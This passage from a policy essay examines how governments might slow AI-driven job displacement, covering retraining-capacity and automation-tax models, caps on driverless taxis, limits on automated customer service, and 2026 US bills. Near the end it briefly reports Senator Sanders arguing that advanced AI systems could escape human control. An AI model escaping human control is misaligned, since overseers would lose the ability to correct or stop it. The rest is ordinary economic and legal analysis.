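An employer that bears none of this cost will automate at the peak however small the saving. Waiting five years would spare workers costs worth 1.29 years of average pay, but it would also forgo five years of savings, which are worth about 3.4 times one year's saving when discounted in the same way. The economy therefore gains from the wait only if AI saves less than about 38% of average pay per displaced worker each year, or about $28,000 at the average pay in Levy Yeyati's data. Waiting would benefit the economy if the employer stood to save $15,000 a year per worker, but not if it stood to save $40,000.

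### Which numbers are measured

| Input | Value | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Displaced workers who leave the labour force on the slower path | 8% | US survey of 1,425 displaced workers, January 2024 |
| Retraining speed with no queue | 1.26 a year | US training records |
| How strongly job prospects affect leaving | – | Studies of longer unemployment benefits, plus an assumption about how many people stay out |
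| Value of free time | 58% of lost pay | Experiment with US job applicants |
| Share of work eventually automated | 35% | Assumed |
| Adjustment capacity | 2.6% of the workforce a year | Assumed |
| Shape of the queue formula | – | Assumed |
| Speeds of adoption | 0.30 and 1 | Assumed |
| Eventual productivity gain | 1.4 to 9.4% | Outside estimates, used as scenarios |

Levy Yeyati adjusts the model until the slower path produces the 8% in the first row, so only the rise to 26% is a result. The survey also recorded people's status at a single moment, so some people counted as having left may since have gone back to work.

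Capacity is the weakest input because no one has measured it. Levy Yeyati sets it equal to peak displacement on the slower path, which is 2.6% of the American workforce, or about 4.5 million people. The main federal programme trained 37,119 displaced workers in its 2024 programme year. Most people who lose a job find another without a formal course, so the true capacity must be far above the number of training places, but it could be half or twice the assumed figure. The faster path needs a productivity gain of 3.4% if capacity is twice that figure and 9.0% if it is half.

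If retraining capacity is even scarcer, the required gain falls again, to 7.6% in the most extreme case. So many people then drop out even on the slower path that slowing down keeps fewer people from dropping out. A country with hardly any retraining would therefore benefit less from a delay than one with a modest retraining system.

The two tax models rest on better data about pay, since economists have followed American wages in routine jobs for decades. Their weak point is data on spending. Lehr and Restrepo found no reliable evidence on how automation changed workers' consumption, so they calculate the tax under four assumptions about borrowing and sharing risk. Beraja and Zorzi assume that workers cannot borrow at all.

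### Whether AI will raise productivity enough

The highest productivity estimate that Levy Yeyati uses, the OECD's 9.4% over ten years, is large enough to justify the faster path on the welfare measure at every level of capacity in the main results. The OECD's lower estimate, 4.1%, is enough only if capacity is ample, and an estimate of 1.4% based on the hours that workers report is never enough.

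Opponents of rapid adoption can reply that the 9.4% falls short of the 12.0% needed when only market output counts. It also falls just short of the 9.5% needed if free time is worth 30% of lost pay. The 30% value is possible because the 58% comes from people who were applying for jobs, not people who had given up. If employers completed the same stretch of adoption even faster, in 2.2 years, the extra acceleration would need a gain of 11.0%.

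However, the OECD estimates date from 2024, and AI has improved greatly since, so a gain well above 9.4% now looks plausible. AI that powerful would probably also replace more work. If it replaced 45% of all work, the required gain would rise to 9.9%. But if the OECD's upper estimate grew in the same proportion, it would reach 12%, which is still more than enough on the welfare measure.

If AI proves that productive, the economy as a whole could come out ahead on the faster path even though 26% of displaced workers never return to work. This measure counts a dollar of lost wages the same as a dollar of profit, so anyone who gives more weight to displaced workers' losses would need a larger gain before accepting the faster path.

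### What delay costs everyone else

Slower automation delays cheaper goods and services for consumers and higher pay for workers in other jobs. Lehr and Restrepo find that these workers give up 1 to 2 percentage points of an 8% gain. In Beraja and Zorzi's model, later generations lose slightly because companies are worth less and pay smaller dividends. Both studies find that a slower pace is better overall, even after counting these losses.

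The models leave out other harms from delay. If AI helps researchers find a medicine, patients lose by waiting for it, and no change in wages makes up for that. A rule limited to call centres or claims departments would mostly avoid this problem. None of the three models includes foreign companies that keep automating while domestic ones wait. Such competition ended several of the union agreements, and would make any slowdown limited to one country more harmful.

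The models also barely cover young people who cannot get a first job. In both tax models, new workers can start in an unaffected occupation, so they lose almost nothing if they cannot enter an automated one. Yet young Americans already seem to be losing ground in the occupations most exposed to AI. Slowing AI adoption might keep some entry-level jobs open for longer, but it might also encourage more students to train for work that will disappear soon after they qualify.

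### Whether slower change keeps people in dying jobs

A clerk whose pay holds up has less reason to retrain. Lehr and Restrepo account for this by modelling cases in which the tax reduces workers' efforts to move by 10, 20 or 50%. The best tax still starts above zero but is phased out sooner. In some cases it becomes a subsidy for automation by 2020, so that workers know early that they would be better off moving.

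Beraja and Zorzi are less worried about discouraging workers from switching occupations. Workers who cannot borrow may switch too readily, because they need higher pay at once and cannot wait for something better. If so, a tax that leads fewer of them to switch does less harm than it seems to, and may even help.

The two arguments probably apply to different people. A 28-year-old agent with rent due may take the first job she finds, while a 50-year-old clerk may stay as long as her pay holds up. A published end date would give the clerk a reason to prepare without cutting her pay first. But the staff and unions at Ratcliffe-on-Soar let most of their first five years of warning pass, so a delay alone does not guarantee that people will prepare.

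### Whether better support could replace delay

Neither Beraja and Zorzi nor Lehr and Restrepo would see a reason to tax automation if a government could pay the right amount to exactly the people technology displaces. But those people are hard to identify, as American officials learned from job losses caused by imports.

Support on that scale is also expensive. Beraja and Zorzi calculate that wage supplements would have to give the average worker in an automated occupation about $19,000 to match the benefit of the tax. That is far less than Germany spent per miner, but in the 1980 American workforce of 107 million, nearly 58 million people would receive it, for a total of about $1.1 trillion. Taxing workers in other occupations about $4,600 each would still leave a gap of $923 billion.

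Ordinary benefits and income taxes do not require officials to find the cause of each layoff. Lehr and Restrepo estimate that these policies already offset about 17% of lost income in the United States, which makes the best automation tax lower and shorter-lived. When their model also lets the government expand this support, the automation tax barely changes. The government raises income tax rates by only about one percentage point, because most of the extra money would go to people not displaced by technology and higher taxes would discourage work. This result is for disruptions that affect a minority of workers. If AI affected most occupations, broad support would miss fewer of the people who needed it.

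Income support also doesn't change employers' decisions about whether to automate. *The AI Layoff Trap* (2026) makes this point about both unconditional cash payments and taxes on profits. If automating raises a firm's profit from $10 million to $12 million, a 25% profit tax leaves it with $9 million instead of $7.5 million, so it still automates. A $3 million charge on the automation itself would exceed the $2 million gain, so the firm would not automate.

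Support can still affect how many workers drop out. Among long-term unemployed Americans between 2007 and 2011, ten extra weeks of benefits cut the monthly chance of leaving the labour force by about half a percentage point, from 9.3%. Levy Yeyati uses this finding to estimate how people respond when waiting becomes more bearable. But benefits don't add training places, so the queue would remain.

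More capacity would reduce the need for delay. Doubling it lowers the productivity gain needed for the faster path from 7.2% to 3.4%, which even the OECD's lower estimate would meet. In the February version, Levy Yeyati also suggests subsidising employers to retrain their own staff, since those workers would never join the public queue. Either measure works best if it is in place before most of the layoffs. A government would have about seven years before displacement peaked on the slower path, and about two on the faster one.

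## Writing and enforcing a deployment schedule for AI

Economists can slow automation in a model by changing one number, but a government has to write a rule, and someone has to be able to check whether a company has broken it. Phase-out laws were easier to enforce because they covered things that were easy to find. A coal power station is hard to hide, and customs officers can weigh a tank of CFCs. AI use can be harder to detect because a bank, for example, can start using AI to answer its customers by changing a setting in software it already has.

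A deployment schedule needs the same parts as a phase-out law. The table lists those parts for two kinds of work AI can now do. Driverless taxis generally need permits, so a regulator can limit their number. A company can buy AI for customer service at home or abroad without asking permission.

| Part of the rule | CFC phase-out | Driverless taxis | Customer-service AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thing counted | Tonnes, weighted by damage to ozone | Cars on the road | Conversations that software settles alone |
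| Party bound | Governments and, through them, producers and importers | Company that holds the permit | Company whose customers are calling |
| Trigger | Calendar dates | A cap that grows every year | Calendar dates |
| Exemptions | Essential uses, such as inhalers | Areas with few taxis | Small firms, night calls |
| Inspector | National regulators and customs | Transport regulator | Industry regulators, where they exist |
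| Money | Fund paid for by rich countries | Permit fees | Tax on AI or general revenue |

### What to count

AI companies measure use in tokens, which are small pieces of text, and an article in The American Prospect points out that they already count tokens to bill their largest customers. In August 2026, Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman from Texas, introduced a bill to tax that use. It would charge large AI companies on the value of the tokens they sell or on their revenue from AI products, according to his office's *Casar Leads Introduction of New Bill To Protect Workers* (2026). *A new bill would tax AI tokens to fund jobs* (Osmonbekov, 2026) reports that the rates would start at 2% of token value and 3% of revenue, and that companies would pay whichever sum was higher. In an interview quoted by TaxProf Blog, Casar says that using both measures would stop companies from escaping the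 tax by redefining a token.

Token use is a poor measure of how many jobs AI replaces, however. Summarising a long complaint for a human agent may take more tokens than refunding a customer with no human involved. The tax is also too small to change many employers' plans. On software costing $5,000 a year, a 3% tax would add at most $150, while an employer that replaced a human agent earning $40,000 would save $3,060 in payroll tax alone. At its starting rates, the bill would mainly raise money, although Casar's office presents it as a way to save jobs as well as to pay for new ones.

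Counting conversations comes closer to measuring work. Some suppliers already count them because they charge for results. Intercom, which sells customer-service software, has charged 99 cents for each conversation its AI resolves without a person.

### Whom to bind

Governments controlled CFCs by limiting a small number of producers, and everyone else had to adapt to what they could still buy. The most capable AI also comes from only a few companies, which makes limiting them attractive, but a developer sells the same model to hospitals, game studios and call centres, and can't easily tell which requests replace a worker. Companies can also avoid the big developers by downloading an open-weight model, which its maker has published for anyone to run on their own computers.

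For open-weight models, Casar's bill would tax the company that deploys the model to reduce workforce costs. Officials would have to show why the company installed the software. Employers in New York have been unwilling to name AI on layoff notices, and they would have even less reason to admit its role if doing so meant owing tax.

It is simpler to bind the company that would otherwise have employed the worker, whatever its software or reasons. Some employers might prefer this. Anna Tavis, a professor of human capital management at New York University, describes AI deployment as a prisoner's dilemma, in which nobody wants to hold back alone. Dunham (2026), in *AI's slowdown fight isn't just tech's problem, it's every employer's*, quotes her view that only government can regulate everyone at the same time. Her argument applies to employers that want to go more slowly but fear their rivals.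 Employers that just want the savings would fight the rule.

### Calendar dates or unemployment figures

Phase-outs have mostly used calendar dates, but American politicians worried about AI have tended to propose triggers based on unemployment. *AI Tax Coming?* (Kumaresan, 2026) describes Senator Brian Schatz's draft, and *Unemployment benefits would get boost under new bill linked to AI fears* (Blake, 2026) covers Senator Ron Wyden's bill. The details of Casar's trigger come from *AI Tax and Work Protection Act*, a summary by the legislation tracker PRIA.

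| Proposal | Trigger | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Schatz draft, March 2026 | Unemployment above 5.5% for two quarters in a row | Automatic federal response |
| Casar bill, August 2026 | Unemployment above 5%, including people who have given up looking because they see no jobs | Higher tax on AI |
| Wyden bill, October 2026 | Unemployment of 8.5% | Benefits for up to 52 weeks instead of 26 |

A national figure might not show the collapse of an occupation. About 2.8 million Americans work as customer-service representatives. If a third of them lost their jobs and none found another, national unemployment would rise only from 4.0% to roughly 4.5%, and none of the three triggers would go off.

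Unemployment within the occupation would be a better measure, but a noisy one. The monthly US household survey probably reaches about 900 people who do this kind of work. If 5% of them are unemployed, the standard error, which measures how far the estimate typically strays by chance, is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.05 \times 0.95}{900}} \approx 0.7 \text{ percentage points}$$

An apparent jump from 5% to 6% could therefore easily be chance. Averaging over a year would give a clearer answer, but by then many of the jobs might have gone. The figure also leaves out young people whom nobody hired. Coakley (2026), in *How Europe Can Survive the AI Labor Transition*, expects AI to take over tasks gradually, leaving jobs with less substance and security before employers abolish them. The figure would miss a cut in a worker's hours from 40 to 25, because the worker would still count as employed.

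A measured trigger can also backfire if it limits the use of AI. If a government announced that it would freeze automation in call centres once unemployment among human agents reached 8%, every employer would want to install automation software before then, which would bring forward the layoffs the freeze was meant to prevent.

Dates avoid this rush, and workers know what to expect. But legislators have to choose them years ahead. One compromise is to publish a date for each step and let a regulator postpone the next step by up to a year if employment in the occupation has fallen faster than planned. American employers already report each worker's pay to their state every quarter for unemployment insurance. Most states don't ask for the worker's occupation, but they could add it to the form.

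### A growing cap on driverless taxis

Nevada already limits the number of driverless taxis. On 19 August, Popa (2026) reported in *Tesla asked Nevada for 5,000 Vegas robotaxis and got 10* that Tesla had asked to run up to 5,000 in Las Vegas and got permission for 10, with a top speed of 45 mph and no airport pickups. The next day, the state's transport authority approved permits for Tesla, Uber and Waymo that together allow up to 8,000 vehicles in the county, according to *8,000 Robotaxis Permitted in Nevada* (Herger, 2026). The 10 cars may be an opening fleet and the 8,000 a ceiling. Either way, the companies had to ask, and the authority could decide how many cars to allow.

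To protect drivers, a city could let the fleet grow only as fast as drivers leave the trade:

$$\Delta V = \frac{q\,D}{s}$$

Here $\Delta V$ is the number of new permits each year, $D$ the number of drivers, $q$ the share of drivers who leave each year and $s$ the number of drivers whose work one car can do. Suppose a city has 10,000 full-time drivers, 12% leave each year, and each car does the work of two drivers because it can run for most of the day. The city would issue 600 permits in the first year and 528 in the second, since fewer drivers would remain. After five years it would have about 5,300 drivers and 2,400 driverless cars, and no driver would have lost work to one.

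The calculation assumes that the number of rides stays the same and that nobody new becomes a driver. As with other forms of attrition, the people who lose out would be those who would otherwise have taken up the job. If cheaper rides attracted more passengers, the city could issue more permits. It could also auction the permits, so that the first companies to arrive would not get them for free, and spend the money on the drivers.

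Washington, DC, is considering a cruder limit. A revised bill from Councilmember Charles Allen would allow each company 200 driverless vehicles, according to Rogers (2026), in *DC Bill Ties Robotaxis to Rideshare Drivers’ Right to Organize*. The cap would control each company's fleet better than the citywide total, because five companies could run 1,000 cars and ten could run 2,000. The bill would also give ride-hail drivers the right to bargain collectively, which federal law generally denies to independent contractors. Drivers would then have someone to negotiate for them when the city reconsidered the cap. The city's regulator could also decide how many cars one remote operator may supervise. If the limit were ten, each company would need 20 remote operators on duty when all 200 of its cars were running.

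Enforcing a schedule for robotaxis is fairly easy because the cars carry number plates and work in public, and the regulator can withdraw the operator's permit. EconoTimes' *Khan Seeks More Robotaxi Powers; London Assembly Urges TfL Fleet Cap* (2026) reports that a committee of London's elected assembly wants the city's transport authority to be able to issue and withdraw permits and limit fleets under national rules planned for 2027.

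A city may lack the legal power to do any of this. Texas has barred its cities from regulating driverless cars since 2017. The definition of "driverless" also matters. Tesla's Cybercabs appeared in New York in 2026 without the permit that autonomous vehicles need for testing. Khalifeh (2026) explains in *Are Tesla's Cybercabs racing past NYC regulators?* that city officials accepted this because the cars have a steering wheel and a person in the driver's seat. That gap does little harm to drivers while someone still has to sit in the driver's seat, but it would matter if a company could have that person watch a screen at home and still call the car "supervised".

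Minneapolis is considering the opposite approach. *Minneapolis is pushing for drivers to sit behind the wheel of Waymos* (Rogelberg, 2026) reports that a proposed ordinance would require companies to put a human safety monitor in each vehicle and pay them at least the minimum wage. These monitors would resemble the firemen on diesel locomotives. The requirement would preserve jobs, though perhaps at lower pay than driving, and would remove much of the saving that makes a driverless taxi worth buying. It would also do nothing to prepare people for its eventual removal.

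### A limit on automated customer service

A rule for customer service might allow a bank, insurer, airline or telephone company to let software settle up to 25% of its conversations with customers in the country from 2028. The limit would rise to 50% in 2030 and 75% in 2032, and end in 2034. Firms with few customers would be exempt, as would calls at night, when many companies have nobody on duty.

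The rule would work best in industries that already have a regulator. A bank keeps records of its dealings with customers, supervisors can demand them, and an agent who knows that the figures are false can report it. The fine would have to be large enough to make cheating unprofitable on average. If an insurer could save $20 million a year by ignoring the limit, and the regulator caught one offender in four, the fine would have to exceed $80 million. Regulators would also have to be willing to impose it, which was the difficulty with Detroit's carmakers.

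Even an honest company could obey the rule and still cut most of its staff. The number of agents it needs is

$$J = \frac{h\,N}{p}$$

Here $N$ is the number of conversations a year, $h$ is the share that people must handle, and $p$ is the number that one agent can handle. The rule controls only $h$.

| Change | Agents needed |
|---|---|
| 10 million conversations, all handled by people, 10,000 per agent | 1,000 |
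| Software settles 25% | 750 |
| AI also drafts replies, so each agent handles twice as many | 375 |
| A better website also prevents a fifth of all enquiries | 300 |

In this example the company cuts 70% of its agents in the first stage while still complying with the schedule. Regulators could limit how many conversations an agent may handle, much as the Indian bank agreements limited the workload of each machine. But agents would then have to work more slowly than their tools allow, and customers would wait longer. The company might also hire people whose only task is to approve whatever the software suggests.

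Another possibility is to limit job cuts directly, by forbidding companies to reduce their customer-service staff by more than, say, 15% a year. This would cover every way of using AI, and regulators could check compliance using payroll records. But a company that was losing customers would need an exemption, and many employers would claim one. The limit also wouldn't affect a new online bank that had never employed any agents.

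Some lawmakers have sought to let customers choose between a person and software. Spain passed a law in December 2025 that gives customers of large companies the right to speak to a person. The same year, US senators Ruben Gallego and Jim Justice proposed a similar right for people who contact a call centre. Companies would have to employ enough agents for the customers who asked for one, and fewer customers would probably ask as the software improved. The number of jobs would then fall as fast as customers accepted the software, which might be quite fast.

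### When the work moves elsewhere

Taxi rides are hard to move abroad because the car has to pick up its passenger on a city street, even if a company in another country supplies the software. Most of the leakage would therefore be local, such as cars coming in from a suburb with no cap.

Companies can move customer service to almost any country. The treaty on CFCs discouraged producers from moving by banning trade in the chemicals, and in products containing them, with countries outside the treaty. Customs officers could find CFCs inside a refrigerator, but they cannot inspect a phone call, and an insurance payment does not show whether a person or a program approved it. A treaty that penalised countries for automating too fast would be very hard to enforce, and none appears to be under negotiation.

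Licensing can also protect some domestic firms from foreign competitors that automate faster. An insurer needs a licence to sell policies in an American state, wherever its staff or computers are, so the state could make the limit on AI a condition of every insurer's licence. The EU's AI Act already applies to companies abroad when people in the EU use the output of their systems. A licence condition would not affect a foreign clothing shop that sells online without a licence.

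However, a rule based on where customers live does not keep jobs near them. An American bank could use agents in Manila to handle the share of calls reserved for humans, and the schedule would then mostly protect Filipino workers. If the rule were instead based on where the call centre is, a company could escape it by closing the centre and sending the calls abroad. To save jobs at home, a government would have to restrict foreign call centres as well as software, which would be a much larger intervention in trade.

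Companies can also avoid some AI taxes by moving their computing abroad. In *Experts unpack proliferating AI tax proposals*, Leddy describes a bill by Representative Andrea Salinas that would charge data centres 1 cent per kilowatt-hour of electricity. Leddy also reports warnings from the Tax Foundation, a think tank, that ending tax breaks for American data centres could push investment overseas. An insurer in Ohio would hardly notice if its software ran in Canada. A tax on AI sales to American customers, wherever the computers are, would be harder to avoid.

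### Laws and bills in 2026

Few of the measures American legislators have passed or proposed are deployment schedules. Brookings calls measures that slow automation "brakes", which are meant to buy time without necessarily discouraging the use of AI. Its other categories are "steers" that influence the choices of workers and employers, "buffers" such as unemployment insurance, and "shifts" such as a shorter working week. Many of the brakes it lists have no set date for loosening, so they could hold AI back indefinitely unless they are repealed.

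| Measure | Status | Effect on the pace of AI |
|---|---|---|
| Illinois bans on AI in place of community college teachers and mental health professionals | Law | Block those uses |
| Human judgment in sensitive decisions, such as health insurance claims | Law in California and several other states | Keeps a person involved |
| Bans on replacing workers such as truck drivers and teachers | Bills in several states | Would block those uses |
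| Washington's cap on driverless cars | Bill | Would limit their number |
| Pause on the most advanced AI until federal rules exist | Bill in Congress | Would delay new models |
| Casar's tax on AI | Bill in Congress | Slight at first; mainly pays for jobs |
| Kelly's AI Horizon Fund | Bill in Congress | Slight; pays for support |
| Wyden's longer unemployment benefits | Bill in Congress | None; pays for support |

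Safety is often the stated reason for laws that slow AI deployment. A law that requires a doctor to review an insurer's refusal protects patients and also preserves some work for doctors, though it may not preserve much, because one doctor can review many refusals. Other state bills would require employers to assess the effects of automation before changing people's jobs. New York legislators have proposed taxing companies that replace workers, or denying those companies subsidies.

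Driverless heavy trucks have come closest to having a real deployment schedule. California's legislature passed bills in 2023 and 2024 that would have required a trained person in any driverless truck weighing more than 10,000 pounds. The 2023 bill would have kept that requirement at least until an official report on safety and jobs, due in 2029 or later. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed both bills.

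Senator Mark Kelly of Arizona has the most detailed plan for paying for support. His bill would tax digital advertising, AI use and the "excess profits" of AI companies, and put the money in an AI Horizon Fund, according to Roll Call's *Tech taxes would drive Kelly’s labor-focused ‘AI Horizon Fund’* (2026). The government would start the fund with a $30 billion loan. Unemployment benefits would replace at least 75% of a worker's wages for 26 weeks, and grants would support paid routes into jobs that depend on human judgment or physical presence. The president of the Teamsters, a union that represents many truck drivers, praised the bill in Office of Sen. Mark Kelly's *Leaders and Stakeholders Support for the Make AI Work for Americans Act* (2026), although it would not stop a haulage company from replacing all its drivers.

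U.S. Senator Mark Warner's proposal is narrower. The *National Workforce Transition Fund Act* (2026) would create a board to support training for workers affected by AI.

In a Senate speech in December 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders called AI a national emergency and urged Congress to ban superintelligence and pause advanced AI (Giella, *Bernie Sanders Declares National Emergency Over AI, Demands Ban*, 2026). Sanders is worried about jobs, but his main argument was that such systems could escape human control. In September, he and Casar had introduced a bill that would pause development until a new federal department had written safety rules. Advanced systems would then need federal approval, and some violations could lead to 20 years in prison (ABC News, *Sen. Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence, create Dept. of AI*, 2026).

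That bill would affect jobs only indirectly. It would probably delay systems that could take over more work, but a company could still replace its agents with the AI it has now. Once the department approved a more capable model, employers in every occupation could start using it on the same day. Any bill that Congress has not passed by early January 2027 will lapse, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

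### The case against any schedule

Opponents can argue that if driverless taxis injure fewer people than human drivers do, as Waymo's own comparisons suggest, each year of a cap on them would lead to avoidable injuries. They can also argue that limiting AI in offices could reduce output without saving any jobs. Coakley cites evidence from more than 12,000 European firms that AI raised productivity by about 4% on average, with no immediate fall in employment.

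A cap also creates a group with a strong interest in keeping it. New York limited the number of its taxis in 1937. By 2014 a permit sold for more than $1 million, and many drivers had borrowed heavily to buy one. Uber had entered the city in 2011 under the rules for pre-booked cars, and as it grew, the price of a permit fell below $200,000. The limit had made rides scarce for decades, and it ruined some of the drivers it was supposed to protect. *New York City has defeated Waymo* (Popa, 2026) reports that the mayor, the taxi lobby and unions were keeping Waymo out of the city in 2026, although it operated in ten others. A government that promised to end a cap after six years would face the same kind of lobbying before it expired.

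Legislators also can't know what AI will be able to do. A timetable for customer service written in 2027 could make little sense by 2030. By then, customers may have AI assistants that call the bank for them, and there seems to be little reason to make a bank pay a person to talk to a program. The law's definitions would need constant revision, and each revision would give companies another chance to lobby for an exception.

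Supporters of a ceiling on the number of jobs lost each year have a good answer to the problem of predicting how fast AI will improve. California's quota for electric cars failed because it required batteries that did not exist yet, whereas a ceiling doesn't require anything to be invented. It costs employers little if AI improves slowly, because they never reach it, and if AI improves suddenly, it keeps the number of people looking for work within what the economy can absorb. A ceiling set too low is also easier to correct than one set too high, just as a city can quickly double its taxi permits but can't quickly bring back drivers who sold their cars and left.

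The safeguards against entrenched interests are weaker. A law can make the cap grow automatically, auction permits for short periods so that nobody comes to depend on their resale value, and require a new vote to extend the limit. These terms would have prevented much of what went wrong with New York's taxi permits. But a later legislature can change them, and the delays to Europe's car deadline show how readily politicians respond to an industry that asks for more time.

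For taxis, there is a reasonable case for a growing cap, as long as the cap grows quickly enough for passengers to benefit from safer cars. The city can count the cars, and the drivers' work can't move abroad. A cap is much less promising for customer service, because a company can obey a limit on automated conversations and still cut most of its agents or move the remaining work to another country. A government would probably do more for agents by requiring longer notice of layoffs and insuring part of their wages, except perhaps in industries such as insurance, where a licence gives the state some control. Equitable Growth's *Five policy planks to prepare U.S. workers for dislocation* (2026) argues that uncertainty about the pace of AI does not justify withholding help from workers now. Unlike wage insurance, a badly designed limit on software would impose costs from its first day, even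 if the layoffs never came.
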